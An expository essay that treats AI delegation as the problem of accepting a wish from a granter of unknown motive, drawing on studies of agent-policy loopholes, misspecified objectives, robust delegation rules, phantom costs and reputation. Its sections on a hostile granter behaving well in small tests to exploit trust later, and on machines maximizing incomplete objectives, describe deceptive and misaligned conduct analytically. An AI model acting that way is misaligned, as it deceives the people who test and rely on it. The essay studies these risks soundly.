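People who write rules for a living leave gaps too, even when nobody is hostile. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the written policies for an airline and a shop in a test of AI customer-service agents. Cao found 17 places, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's, where the policy was silent, ambiguous or contradictory enough that a competent agent could justify more than one action. Cao found all of these loopholes by reading the text before looking at what any agent had done.

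The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. It leaves unclear whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight, or whether an agent may cancel a ticket and book another to get the same result as a forbidden change. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a loophole. Three AI models tried each task four times, succeeding in 37 per cent of their attempts at those seven tasks and 51 per cent at the others. The test accepted only one reading of the rules, so some of the failures were defensible answers.

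None of the shop's 114 tasks was affected, although its policy also had gaps. For instance, it was unclear whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it. An agent never got to decide, because modifying an order changed its status and the software then rejected further changes. The airline's software left much more to the agent's judgement. The airline's policy was also more complicated, so Cao couldn't separate the effect of the shop's software from that of its simpler rules.

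A later version of the test revised all seven airline tasks one at a time without changing the policy. Two of the tasks depended on the same gap in the policy, about upgrading and then changing a flight. The revision allowed this in one task and refused it in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both cases and any future ones. A wisher who adds a clause for each frightening example risks the same inconsistency.

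The shop's software suggests a different kind of protection, which limits what the granter can do instead of listing what it may not do. *Constraints for wish construction* proposes such rules for a genie. The genie can use its abilities only to grant wishes, so it would be hostile at most when asked. Its magic can have only physical effects, and whatever it creates must then obey the laws of physics without further magic. These rules reduce the genie's power to harm without requiring the wisher to foresee particular outcomes. They still allow serious harm, such as a gas explosion, that obeys the laws of physics. The wisher also can't impose these rules, so they help only if the genie already has such limits.

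### Leaving something out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use his story to introduce the mathematical question of when leaving something out of an objective does this much damage. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes and maximizes it.

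They first proved that if the state of the world settles under this pressure, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility is sure to end up below any given level. For each level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. At least one unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails, because some incomplete objective could be pursued forever without driving utility permanently below some level.

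Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The machine has to raise only revenue and engagement, and it does so by lowering the other two equally. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the machine continues past that point. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

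An obvious constraint would be to leave everything else as it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine holds the unmentioned attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. In the example, this constraint makes the request safe but worthless, because with diversity and well-being each fixed at 7, the remaining resources are already in their best use and the total stays at 16. The designers would do better to include revenue and diversity in the request and hold the other two attributes constant. The machine would then move revenue and diversity to 5 each, for a total of 18. A further request about engagement and well-being would bring the total to 20.

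If the trade-offs are smooth enough, a series of requests like this converges on the best possible state. For this to work, the designers must see the result of each request before making the next, and the machine must keep a large and partly unknown set of things constant. A wisher with only one wish can't meet the first requirement, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the second is hard to meet.

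Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered the worst machine that fits their description. It makes progress on its objective by raising a mentioned attribute slightly, while cutting an unmentioned one enormously. The person can replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off, but the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once and gaining nothing, which amounts to refusing the wish. To get a better guarantee, they had to assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only when doing so increases a mentioned one. An indifferent granter might well behave this way, but a hostile one would have no reason to.

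### Rules for the worst kind of agent

Some rules work well even when the wisher doesn't know the granter's aims. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) studied a principal who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent whose preferences the principal is unsure of. For example, a school lets a teacher grade students whose work only the teacher has seen. Frankel looked for the rule that gives the school the best result if the teacher is the worst type.

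If the teacher sees all the work before grading any of it, the best rule is a strict curve, where the school fixes the list of grades in advance and the teacher only ranks the students. This stops a lenient teacher from giving extra A's and a harsh one from withholding them. Every type of teacher agrees with the school on the ranking, because if a weaker student has the higher of two grades, swapping the grades makes both the school and the teacher at least as well off.

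The 2011 draft of the paper calculates how much this rule helps, assuming that the quality of each student's work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that the school's loss is the square of the gap between quality and grade. Without consulting the teacher, the school would give everyone 0.5 and lose 1/12 per student on average. With N students, ranking removes (N − 1)/(N + 1) of that loss. For nine students, the grades would run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the rule would remove 80 per cent of the loss. For 99 students, it would remove 98 per cent. The rule doesn't help with a single student, because there is nothing to rank, and it doesn't help a wisher who makes one decision with one granter for the same reason.

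The result also depends on what the devil can choose. Every possible teacher's preferences must have *increasing differences*, meaning that the teacher gains at least as much from raising a better student's grade as from making the same change for a worse student. Teachers may be lenient, harsh or fond of extremes, but none may want the best students to do badly. Frankel also assumes that the teacher has to take part and that some possible types have extreme preferences. A looser rule can do better when the types are less varied. For example, if the school knows that the teacher's only fault is a constant bias towards high or low grades, it can fix the class average and let the teacher decide the rest.

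A hostile teacher would reverse the ranking. With nine students, the school's average loss would be 17/60, or about 0.28, compared with 1/12, or about 0.08, for ignoring the teacher altogether. An honest ranking would reduce the loss to 1/60. The threshold probability is therefore

(17/60 − 5/60)/(17/60 − 1/60) = 12/16 = 0.75.

Frankel's rules protect a wisher from many kinds of self-interested granter, even when the wisher doesn't know which kind they have met. The rules limit the granter to choices on which its preferences and the wisher's agree, but there are no such choices when the granter wants the opposite of whatever the wisher wants. If there is more than a one in four chance that the teacher wants to reverse the grades, the school should not ask for a ranking.

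### Constraints that backfire

Besides failing to prevent harm, a constraint can leave the wisher worse off by excluding good outcomes. For example, forbidding damage to the walls of the burning building would stop a firefighter from breaking through one to reach the mother. Suppose a clause raises the value of a wish's worst outcome from −900 to −800 but lowers the value of what a friendly granter can provide from 100 to 60. If the chance of a friendly granter is 0.8 and the worst outcome occurs otherwise, the clause lowers the wish's expected value from 80 − 180 = −100 to 48 − 160 = −112, even though it improves the worst outcome.

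A clause can also tell a hostile granter what would hurt, as the father does when he asks for money without any harm to his son. Suppose the granter has a 0.8 chance of being friendly, and a hostile granter has a 0.3 chance of finding the ruinous outcome and otherwise provides the fortune by mistake. The wish for a fortune is then worth 100 − 200 × 0.3 = +40. If the clause raises the chance of finding ruin to 0.6 and leaves other ways to cause it, the wish is worth −20. The clause has turned a wish worth making into one the wisher should refuse. A clause still never lowers the worst case, but it may tell a hostile granter enough to bring that case about.

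Finally, a constraint can create ill will. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with people. One person, the principal, depended on the performance of another, the agent, and could impose a minimum before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, although it should only help the principal if the agent is selfish and would otherwise do as little as possible. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

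The effect on the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as control increased. Suppose an agent would freely provide 20 units, but resents any minimum and responds by providing 8 units or the minimum, whichever is more. The principal loses 12 units by setting a minimum of 5, loses 5 by setting a minimum of 15, and gains 5 by setting a minimum of 25. With this agent, the principal should impose either a strict minimum or none. A wisher who adds a few weak clauses may likewise cause offence without gaining much protection.

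Later evidence suggests the effect is smaller than it first appeared. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with a total of 364 students. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. They also report a contrast between how the students played and how they answered the original study's questionnaire about their motivation in imaginary jobs. The students' behavior in the game is the better guide to how an agent would respond to a constraint.

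Even a small effect can matter when the stakes are as unequal as they are in the wish for a fortune. A wisher who puts the chance of a friendly granter at 0.92 values that wish at 92 − 72 = +20. If a list of suspicious clauses offended the granter enough to lower the chance to 0.87, the value would fall to 87 − 117 = −30. The clauses would have to raise the worst outcome from −900 to about −515 to make up for the offence. This concern doesn't apply to a device, which can't take offence, or to a granter that already wants the worst for the wisher, since it can't become more hostile.

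## What the offer and the granter's record say about motives

To use any threshold, a wisher needs to estimate how likely the granter is to be friendly. The first evidence is usually that the granter has made an offer at all.

### The offer as evidence

Suppose a wisher thinks that 95 per cent of all granters are friendly. At that probability, the fortune that is worth 100 from a friendly granter and −900 from a hostile one has an expected value of +50, so the wisher would accept it. But suppose also that friendly granters approach only 10 per cent of the strangers they come across, while hostile ones approach every stranger because they are looking for victims. *Bayes's rule*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a granter who has made an offer is friendly:

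(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.095/0.145 ≈ 0.66.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 granters who each meet one stranger, 950 are friendly and 50 are hostile. If 95 of the friendly granters and all 50 hostile ones offer a wish, about one offer in three comes from a hostile granter, even though only one granter in twenty is hostile. A granter who makes an offer therefore has about a 0.66 probability of being friendly, which gives the fortune an expected value of about −245. Accepting is worthwhile only when that probability is above 0.9, so a wisher who would have trusted a granter picked at random should refuse one who walks up and offers a wish.

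The calculation is shorter in odds. The wisher starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the granter is friendly, and the offer reduces them by a factor of ten, to 1.9 to 1. Accepting the fortune requires odds of at least 9 to 1, so the offer is enough to justify refusal if hostile granters are more than about 2.1 times as likely as friendly ones to approach a stranger. Because only this ratio matters, the rarity of such offers doesn't make them more suspicious if friendly and hostile granters are equally reluctant to approach strangers.

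The figure of 10 per cent is invented, and a wisher meeting a genie for the first time would have to guess the real one. One reason to expect the ratio to be unfavourable to the wisher is that an enemy gains from each new victim, while a benefactor may prefer to help people it knows. But the ratio could favour the wisher if a hostile granter feared discovery and approached very few people, or if a benefactor with unlimited power approached everyone.

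The offer is evidence about the granter only if the granter chose to make it. In "The Monkey's Paw," the paw makes no offer, and White gets it by pulling it from the fire. The choice to pass it on is Morris's, and he would rather burn it. His reluctance makes it less likely that he is cheating White and more likely that the paw is dangerous.

### When someone else's willingness is a warning

A similar inference underlies a famous result in economics. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered traders who each receive some private information and might want to use it to make a profitable deal. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

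- The traders are at least weakly risk-averse, so they never prefer a gamble to getting its average value for certain.
- Before the information arrives, they have already made every trade that would benefit someone without harming anyone else.
- They agree about how to interpret new information, even if they started with different opinions.
- When they agree on a trade, it is *common knowledge* that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing. Each of them knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

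Under these conditions, private information can't give the traders a reason to trade. Any deal they all accept leaves each of them no better off, and if they are strictly risk-averse they make no deal. They have already made every mutually useful trade, so the only motive left is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet suggests that it isn't favourable. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

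Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example can be retold as a bet on a harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good, and Bob wins a dollar from Ann if it is bad. There are five possible weather reports, with these joint probabilities:

| Report | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

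Ann can't tell report 1 from report 2, or 3 from 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose it is report 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a bad one. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest twice as likely as a good one, so both are keen to bet.

If Ann considers only how Bob would act on his own evidence, she learns nothing, because he would want to bet under both report 3 and report 4. She also has to consider how Bob would reason about her. Bob would certainly refuse under report 1, which strongly favours a good harvest. So if Ann had seen "1 or 2" and Bob had accepted, she could have inferred that the report was 2 and that she was likely to lose. She would therefore refuse whenever she saw "1 or 2", and by the same reasoning Bob would refuse whenever he saw "4 or 5". Both would still accept only under report 3,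 which makes the two harvests equally likely, so neither will bet if they are even slightly risk-averse.

A wish differs from these trades in what the granter may want. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, each trader cares only about their own goods and always wants more of them, so nobody would give anything away. A friendly granter wants the wisher to be better off, so until it grants the wish, a deal that would benefit both sides remains, which breaks the second assumption. A self-interested granter may also gain from a fair deal. For example, a jinni sealed in a jar could honestly offer riches in return for its freedom.

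The theorem's reasoning fits a hostile granter, which gains exactly when the wisher loses. If such a granter also knows more than the wisher about what the wish will lead to, its eagerness to grant the wish is enough reason to refuse. A wisher who isn't sure whether the granter is hostile should look for a motive for the offer that doesn't involve harming the wisher.

### Offers that are too generous

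People seem to look for motives in this way without being told to. In *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024) report ten experiments with 4,205 participants. In the first, a student approached strangers on a university campus with chocolate-chip cookies that he said were left over from a meal with friends. He offered some people a cookie and offered others two dollars to eat one. Of the 182 people whose responses counted, 39.4 per cent of those offered only a cookie ate it, compared with 20.5 per cent of those also offered money. Many said afterwards that they had thought something was wrong with the cookies. Vonasch and colleagues call these suspected drawbacks *phantom costs*, and note that they may be real.

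The other nine experiments used imaginary situations, so they measured what people said they would do. In one, participants imagined being construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour. Their willingness to take a job rose with the wage up to $35 an hour and then fell. On a scale from −10 to +10, willingness averaged 4.09 at the normal wage and 0.58 at $960 an hour. In Iran, people who imagined being cleaners were most willing to work at twice the normal wage, and less willing at twenty times the normal wage than at the normal wage.

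According to Vonasch and colleagues, people imagine phantom costs when they expect the other side to be self-interested, the offer is more generous than self-interest would allow, and nothing else explains it. A drawback that explains the generosity should therefore make an offer more attractive, because people no longer have to imagine a worse one. Participants in one experiment read about a flight in Indonesia that cost much less than its rivals. On the same scale from −10 to +10, they rated their willingness to buy the ticket at 5.26 when it cost $205 and at −1.07 when it cost $15. When they also read that the $15 flight had small, uncomfortable seats, their willingness rose to 1.44.

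An explanation doesn't always remove the suspicion completely. In another experiment, a woman in a park recommended a path with a nice view. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's willingness to take it averaged 1.56 if she offered no money, −0.56 if she offered $20 without saying why, and 0.70 if she explained the offer by saying that she was on a game show and would win if they walked that way. A granter who admits to an ordinary motive may be easier to believe than one who claims to act out of pure kindness. But a hostile granter can also invent a motive, so an explanation is good evidence only if an enemy would find it harder to give, for instance because the wisher can check it.

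Vonasch and colleagues argue that refusing such offers is reasonable. Whether it is depends on how much the extra money increases the possible gain and the suspicion. Accepting is better when the odds that the granter is friendly, multiplied by the possible gain, exceed the possible loss. If a bonus triples the gain, it makes the offer less attractive only if a hostile granter is more than three times as likely as a friendly one to add it. So someone who values a cookie at a dollar, and would have eaten a free one, can reasonably refuse a cookie with two dollars only if they think a person with a tainted cookie is more than three times as likely to offer money as someone with a safe one. That is plausible when the person claims to be getting rid of leftovers.

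The size of an offer may also be evidence about the granter's motives. At p = 0.8 and a possible harm of 900, the wisher should refuse a fortune worth 100 but accept one worth 300. This is correct if the wisher names the sum, because the wisher's greed is no evidence about the granter. If the granter names it, the larger promise may be a bad sign, and the wisher should refuse if hostile granters are more than 4/3 times as likely as friendly ones to promise the larger fortune.

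Later experiments extended these findings to machines. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, describe an earlier study that repeated the cookie experiment with a person and with a small humanoid robot, Nao. Offering two dollars with the cookie raised phantom costs for both. In their own study, 664 Americans imagined a person or one of five robots offering them a parking space, either alone or with $10. The money led people to credit the agent with more of a mind and to suspect more hidden costs. Vonasch also worked on the original research, so this is not an independent check of its result.

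Lebrun and colleagues also mention a vending machine that gives out too many snacks, which its user would probably assume is broken. If a mindless device like the Outcome Pump gives too much without explanation, its user similarly has reason to suspect a fault rather than ill will.

A refusal doesn't by itself show that someone distrusts the person making the offer, because people also turn down free things for other reasons. Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire* describes research on a class that was either free or cost the equivalent of one cent. People who would have had to write a résumé first were less interested in the free class than in the one-cent class, even though one of the researchers had thought a one-cent price might make people suspicious. The main drawback was the effort of writing a résumé, which everyone knew about.

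### The record of past wishes

White also knows that the paw's first owner used his last wish to ask for death. Suppose one person in ten would ask for death after two wishes from a hostile granter, but only one in 1,000 would after two wishes from a friendly one. Someone who began with odds of 19 to 1 that the granter was friendly should divide them by 100, which leaves a probability of about 0.16. Even if a wish for death were only five times as likely with a hostile granter, the probability would fall to 0.79, still below the 0.9 threshold for wishing for a fortune.

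The evidence would be weaker if the first owner was already desperate when he found the paw. Desperate people have more reason to gamble on a wish, so many of those who make one may be desperate, and some of them might have asked for death after any disappointment. White would need to know what the man's life was like before his first wish.

The record can also mislead because some wishers never report back. A granter that kills half of its wishers and satisfies the other half would leave only satisfied wishers to describe it. Someone who hears ten happy stories should therefore ask how many people made wishes in total. Missing reports can also make a granter look worse than it is, because people who are delighted with a magic lamp may keep quiet in case someone steals it.

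#### The traveller's third wish

In *Planescape: Torment*, an old woman who grants wishes tells a man with no memory that his second wish undid his first. Before asking who he was, he could have worked out what the first wish had been. If the second wish restored his original state, he must have had no memory before the first wish either, and a man with no memory would very likely ask who he is, as he then did again. He had also regretted that wish enough to use another to undo it.

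An earlier wisher's regret is especially good evidence when that person had the same knowledge and desires as the present one. In this case, the regret counts more clearly against the wish than against the granter, because the old woman may have answered truthfully the first time and the truth may have been unbearable. The earlier wisher's second wish apparently worked as he intended. This does little to show that she is friendly, since a request to restore one particular state may have given her no way to do harm.

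A better third wish might be to know what went wrong with the first. The explanation would give him information he could use in future, but if the trouble was the truth about who he is, it might reveal that truth again. He also has only the old woman's word for any of this. If she is hostile, she could have made up both earlier wishes to frighten him away from a useful one.

### Why a small test may teach nothing

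A wisher with several wishes could try to build a better record of the granter's behavior by asking for something small and watching what it does. In the models in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by consistently providing accurate information or useful services. Sobel also describes when such an agent benefits from exploiting its reputation. The weakness in the wisher's plan is therefore that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend at first, since this will bring it better opportunities to do harm later.

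At p = 0.8, the wisher first asks for a dinner worth 10, which a hostile granter could spoil, leaving the wisher 20 worse off. If the dinner is good, the wisher may come back and ask for the fortune. Suppose a hostile granter gains whatever the wisher loses. It gains 20 if it spoils the dinner, but permanently loses the wisher's trust. If it serves a good dinner, it loses 10 but may later get the chance to do 900 of harm. It therefore does better to serve a good dinner if there is more than a one in 30 chance that the wisher will return for the fortune.

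If every hostile granter serves a good dinner, the wisher learns nothing from the test. The chance of a friendly granter remains 0.8, and the fortune is still worth −100. But a wisher who understands this won't ask for the fortune, and a hostile granter who expects that has no reason to serve a good dinner. In equilibrium, a hostile granter serves a good dinner four times in nine, and a wisher who gets one asks for the fortune one time in 30. A good dinner then raises the probability of a friendly granter to 0.9, at which the fortune is worth 0. Both sides are indifferent between their options, so neither can do better by changing its behaviour.

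In this example, the test never makes the fortune worth more than refusing, but it does make the dinner safer. Some hostile granters behave well because they hope for a chance to do more harm later. This makes the dinner worth about 6.7 to the wisher, compared with 4 if there were no further wishes. The effect depends on the dinner permitting only small harm. If a hostile granter could do the full 900 of harm through the dinner, it would have no reason to wait for a larger wish.

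Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how reputation affects the management of secret intelligence sources, report that research following Sobel's found a similar pattern, in which a period of building trust typically comes before exploitation in equilibrium. Starting small can still be sensible, since it limits the loss from an enemy who can't wait for higher stakes. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed repeated exchanges of messages between two parties, one of whom doesn't know how far their interests conflict. In the equilibria they focus on, the stakes rise over time if the possible conflict is large.

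This method works poorly on a genie. After centuries in a lamp, a genie can probably wait through two harmless wishes. If it grants only three, it also knows that it will have no use for a good reputation after the third. Its good behaviour on the first two wishes is therefore weak evidence about the third, which is when a careful wisher would finally feel confident enough to ask for something large.

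A wisher learns much more from a bad result than from a good one. White's request for two hundred pounds was fairly modest, and Herbert's death gave him an excellent reason not to make another wish. An indifferent granter is easier to test, because it has no motive to hide how it works. A user could learn a lot about an Outcome Pump by asking it to move a chair. But the device might move a chair harmlessly and still use an explosion for a harder task, so even an honest test is informative only about similar wishes.

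### Better odds from a person than from chance

A wisher has to estimate the chance that the granter is friendly and decide how high that chance must be. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people require the same chance of a good outcome when it depends on another person as when it depends on luck. Participants could take a certain $10 or accept a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. They stated their *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest chance of the $15 outcome at which they would take the gamble. This has the same formula as the threshold probability, with the certain $10 as the default. For someone who cares only about the average payment, it is 2/7, or about 0.29.

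The study had three versions, with 145 participants in all. In the first, chance decided the outcome and nobody else was involved. In the second, chance still decided, but another person's payment depended on the result. In the third, this other person chose between splitting $30 evenly and keeping $22, which left the participant $8.

| Version | Who or what decides | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
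|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble alone | Chance | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Gamble that also pays another person | Chance | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | The other person | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The second and third versions had the same possible payments, so a dislike of ending up with less than the other person doesn't explain the difference. A low opinion of other people shouldn't explain it either, because participants took the gamble only if the actual share of trustworthy partners (29 per cent) was at least the minimum they had stated. Someone who expected most partners to be selfish therefore had no reason to state a higher minimum.

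Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people whose trust is betrayed suffer a loss beyond the money. The averages give a rough estimate of its size. For a person who otherwise cares only about money, a minimum of 0.54 would mean that receiving $8 from a partner who had kept $22 felt like receiving about $4.

They acknowledged that other dislikes could produce the same answers, such as a dislike of giving up control, judging a stranger or depending on someone's kindness. They favoured a dislike of betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. An employer who only disliked losing control would have no reason to do that.

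#### Later evidence

The finding has had a mixed reception. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues gave similar choices to people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that they generally required better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* put the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

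The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, which reports two laboratory studies with 841 participants. The researchers made sure participants thought they were equally likely to win in a trust game and in a lottery, then observed which risks they took. Neither study showed any sign of betrayal aversion, and participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery. The researchers' explanation is that people trust strangers even when sceptical because they feel uneasy about showing distrust.

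The difference in method may explain some of the conflict, since stating a minimum probability in private differs from deciding whether to trust a particular person. A wisher facing a genie is closer to the second situation, and might accept a bad offer out of politeness. The larger studies are a good reason not to assume that people in general are extra cautious towards other people.

#### Is the extra caution rational?

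If betrayal hurts more than bad luck, the extra caution is consistent with expected utility. The wisher should include the hurt in the value of the bad outcome, which raises the threshold. How much it rises depends on whether the hurt grows with the stakes. If betrayal adds a fixed 100 to the loss of 900, the threshold for the fortune rises only from 0.9 to about 0.91. Judging by the averages in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, betrayal made the loss about two and a half times as large. If the same were true of the fortune, the threshold would be about 0.96.

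Someone might also be cautious out of habit, because people, unlike dice, can choose their victims. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, but the reason for it didn't apply in the experiment, where the experimenters paired strangers at random and kept them anonymous.

The reason does apply to a genie, because a hostile granter can choose its victims. But that possibility affects the estimate of the granter's motives, not the threshold. The wisher who lowered the chance of a friendly granter from 0.95 to 0.66 because of the offer has already allowed for enemies who seek out people to harm. Also requiring better odds would count the same danger twice.

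## Refusing one wish and refusing the granter altogether

Refusing a wish leaves the wisher free to make a different one. In the earlier examples, a wisher at p = 0.8 should refuse the fortune, worth −100, but ask for the low-risk dinner, worth +4. Refusing the granter altogether means never letting that granter choose anything on the wisher's behalf.

A wisher who could judge every wish correctly and without effort would have no reason to refuse the granter altogether, since they could make the good wishes and turn down the bad ones. Whether to refuse altogether becomes a serious question when the wisher has to decide before knowing what requests will come up, as when someone hires a steward or gives software access to a bank account.

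Suppose a share f of the wisher's future requests will be like the fortune and the rest like the dinner, and the wisher must hand over all of them or none. The average value of a request is then

4(1 − f) − 100f = 4 − 104f,

which is above zero only if f is below 1/26. A wisher who would happily make 24 requests out of every 25 should still refuse this granter altogether if they can't hold back the twenty-fifth.

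### Accuracy, values and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of this choice. The paper focuses on when people should let AI systems decide things for them, but the theory applies to any *delegation*, meaning any case where a principal lets an agent choose on their behalf from a set of options. Whether the principal should delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, which covers the decisions it would face and the options it would have.

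A friendly granter, as defined earlier, has both perfect accuracy and perfect values. If we separate the two, a granter can mean well but make mistakes, or it can want something slightly different from what the wisher wants but know much more.

An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how these factors compete. Alice can open a box equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can look into another box first, which lets him rule out one of the three values for Alice's box. If he wanted exactly what she wants, she would get about 2.33 on average by letting him decide.

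But Bob is equally likely to value an opened box at 4 more than Alice does or at 3 less. If he values it more, he opens it whatever he has seen, so his extra knowledge makes no difference and Alice gets the same average of 2. If he values it less, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, which is too cautious and gives her about 1.83. Delegating therefore gives Alice about 1.92 on average, which is less than 2, so she should keep the decision. Bob's knowledge would have raised her average by 0.33 if he shared her values, but the difference in their values lowers it by slightly more than that.

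### Letting an agent decide everything

The most demanding kind of trust is a willingness to let the agent make any decision at all. Herrmann and colleagues begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same decisions, so that only its beliefs differ from hers. They use a theorem that Kevin Dorst and colleagues published in 2021. It states that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if she *totally trusts* the agent. Let X be any quantity with an uncertain value, A(X) the agent's estimate of it, and E the principal's own expectation. Total trust means that

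E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every X and every number t. In other words, if she learns only that the agent expects something to be worth at least 10, she must also expect it to be worth at least 10.

An agent can meet this standard without being certain of anything. In a simple case from the paper, the principal thinks two states of the world are equally likely. The agent gives the first state a probability of 0.8 when it is true, and the second a probability of 0.9 when that is true. A bet wins 1 if it names the right state and loses 1 if it names the wrong one. The principal expects to get 0 if she bets for herself and 1 if she delegates, because the agent would always name the right state.

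The second theorem allows the agent's values to differ too. Write u for the principal's utility, v for the agent's, and k for everything she might learn about the agent's beliefs and values. Let A now stand for the agent's expectation when k is true. She should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every k she thinks possible and any two acts a and b,

if E[u(a) | k] > E[u(b) | k], then A[v(a)] > A[v(b)].

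So once she knows how the agent thinks and what it wants, the agent must share all her strict preferences. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes that for any two acts and any event, there is an act that follows the first if the event occurs and the second if it doesn't. The remaining assumptions are technical conditions about ties and about acts with a fixed result.

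The assumption about combinations makes the standard so high. If the principal and agent would disagree about a and b given k, someone could offer two options that differ as a and b do if k is true and are otherwise identical. The choice would matter only if k were true, and in that case the agent would choose wrongly.

#### A bet on rain

Disagreement does less damage when the range of decisions is narrow. In another of the paper's examples, the principal thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent shares her values and gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. She also thinks the agent is far too timid, so a forecast of 0.6 would make her sure that it will rain, and a forecast of 0.4 would make her sure that it won't.

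| Price of the ticket | Value if she decides | Value if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 − x | 0.5(1 − x) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.5(1 − x) |
| Above 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys the ticket only when it will rain, which is better than she can do alone. At other prices, the agent does what she would have done. Delegating is never worse than deciding for herself, so she should let the agent handle any offer of this kind.

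She and the agent still disagree about some of these bets. If the price is 0.9 and the agent's forecast is 0.6, she would want to buy, because she is now sure of rain, but the agent would refuse. This costs her nothing here, since she would also have refused without the forecast. It would cost her something if the range of offers were wider. For example, if a seller offered the ticket at 0.9 only when the agent's forecast was 0.6, accepting would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to her, but the agent would refuse. So she can trust this agent with ordinary bets on rain, but not with every decision.

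#### Every decision, some decisions or none

A wisher can reasonably ask for the fortune if the granter has more than a 0.9 chance of being friendly. But under the second theorem, the wisher must rule out a hostile granter completely before letting the granter decide everything. However small the chance of hostility, two options could have the same result with a friendly granter, while one of them leads to ruin with a hostile one. A hostile granter would pick that one, but the wisher could have avoided it by choosing for themselves.

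Nobody is likely to face a choice as contrived as that, so the theorem is a better argument against unlimited trust than against trusting an agent with a wide range of ordinary decisions. It gives even less support to refusing the granter altogether. With most granters, the wisher will have at least one decision worth handing over and at least one they would rather keep, which rules out both a blanket refusal and delegating everything.

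Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties maximize expected utility, though they admit that real people and AI systems often don't. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify when both parties are rational and easy to interpret, it will be harder with agents whose aims are opaque.

### How reach changes the choice

A principal who has to commit in advance should compare the decisions she would face with those the agent would face. A more capable agent may have options that she lacks, and may get into situations that she would never have met.

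In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average contents are worth having. Alice can reach three boxes, with averages of 2, 0 and about −1.67. Bob can reach these and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each is offered a random box from those they can reach, Alice gets 2/3 on average, or about 0.67, and Bob gets 9.5/5, or 1.9. Alice does better by letting Bob act for her, although he is no wiser than she is.

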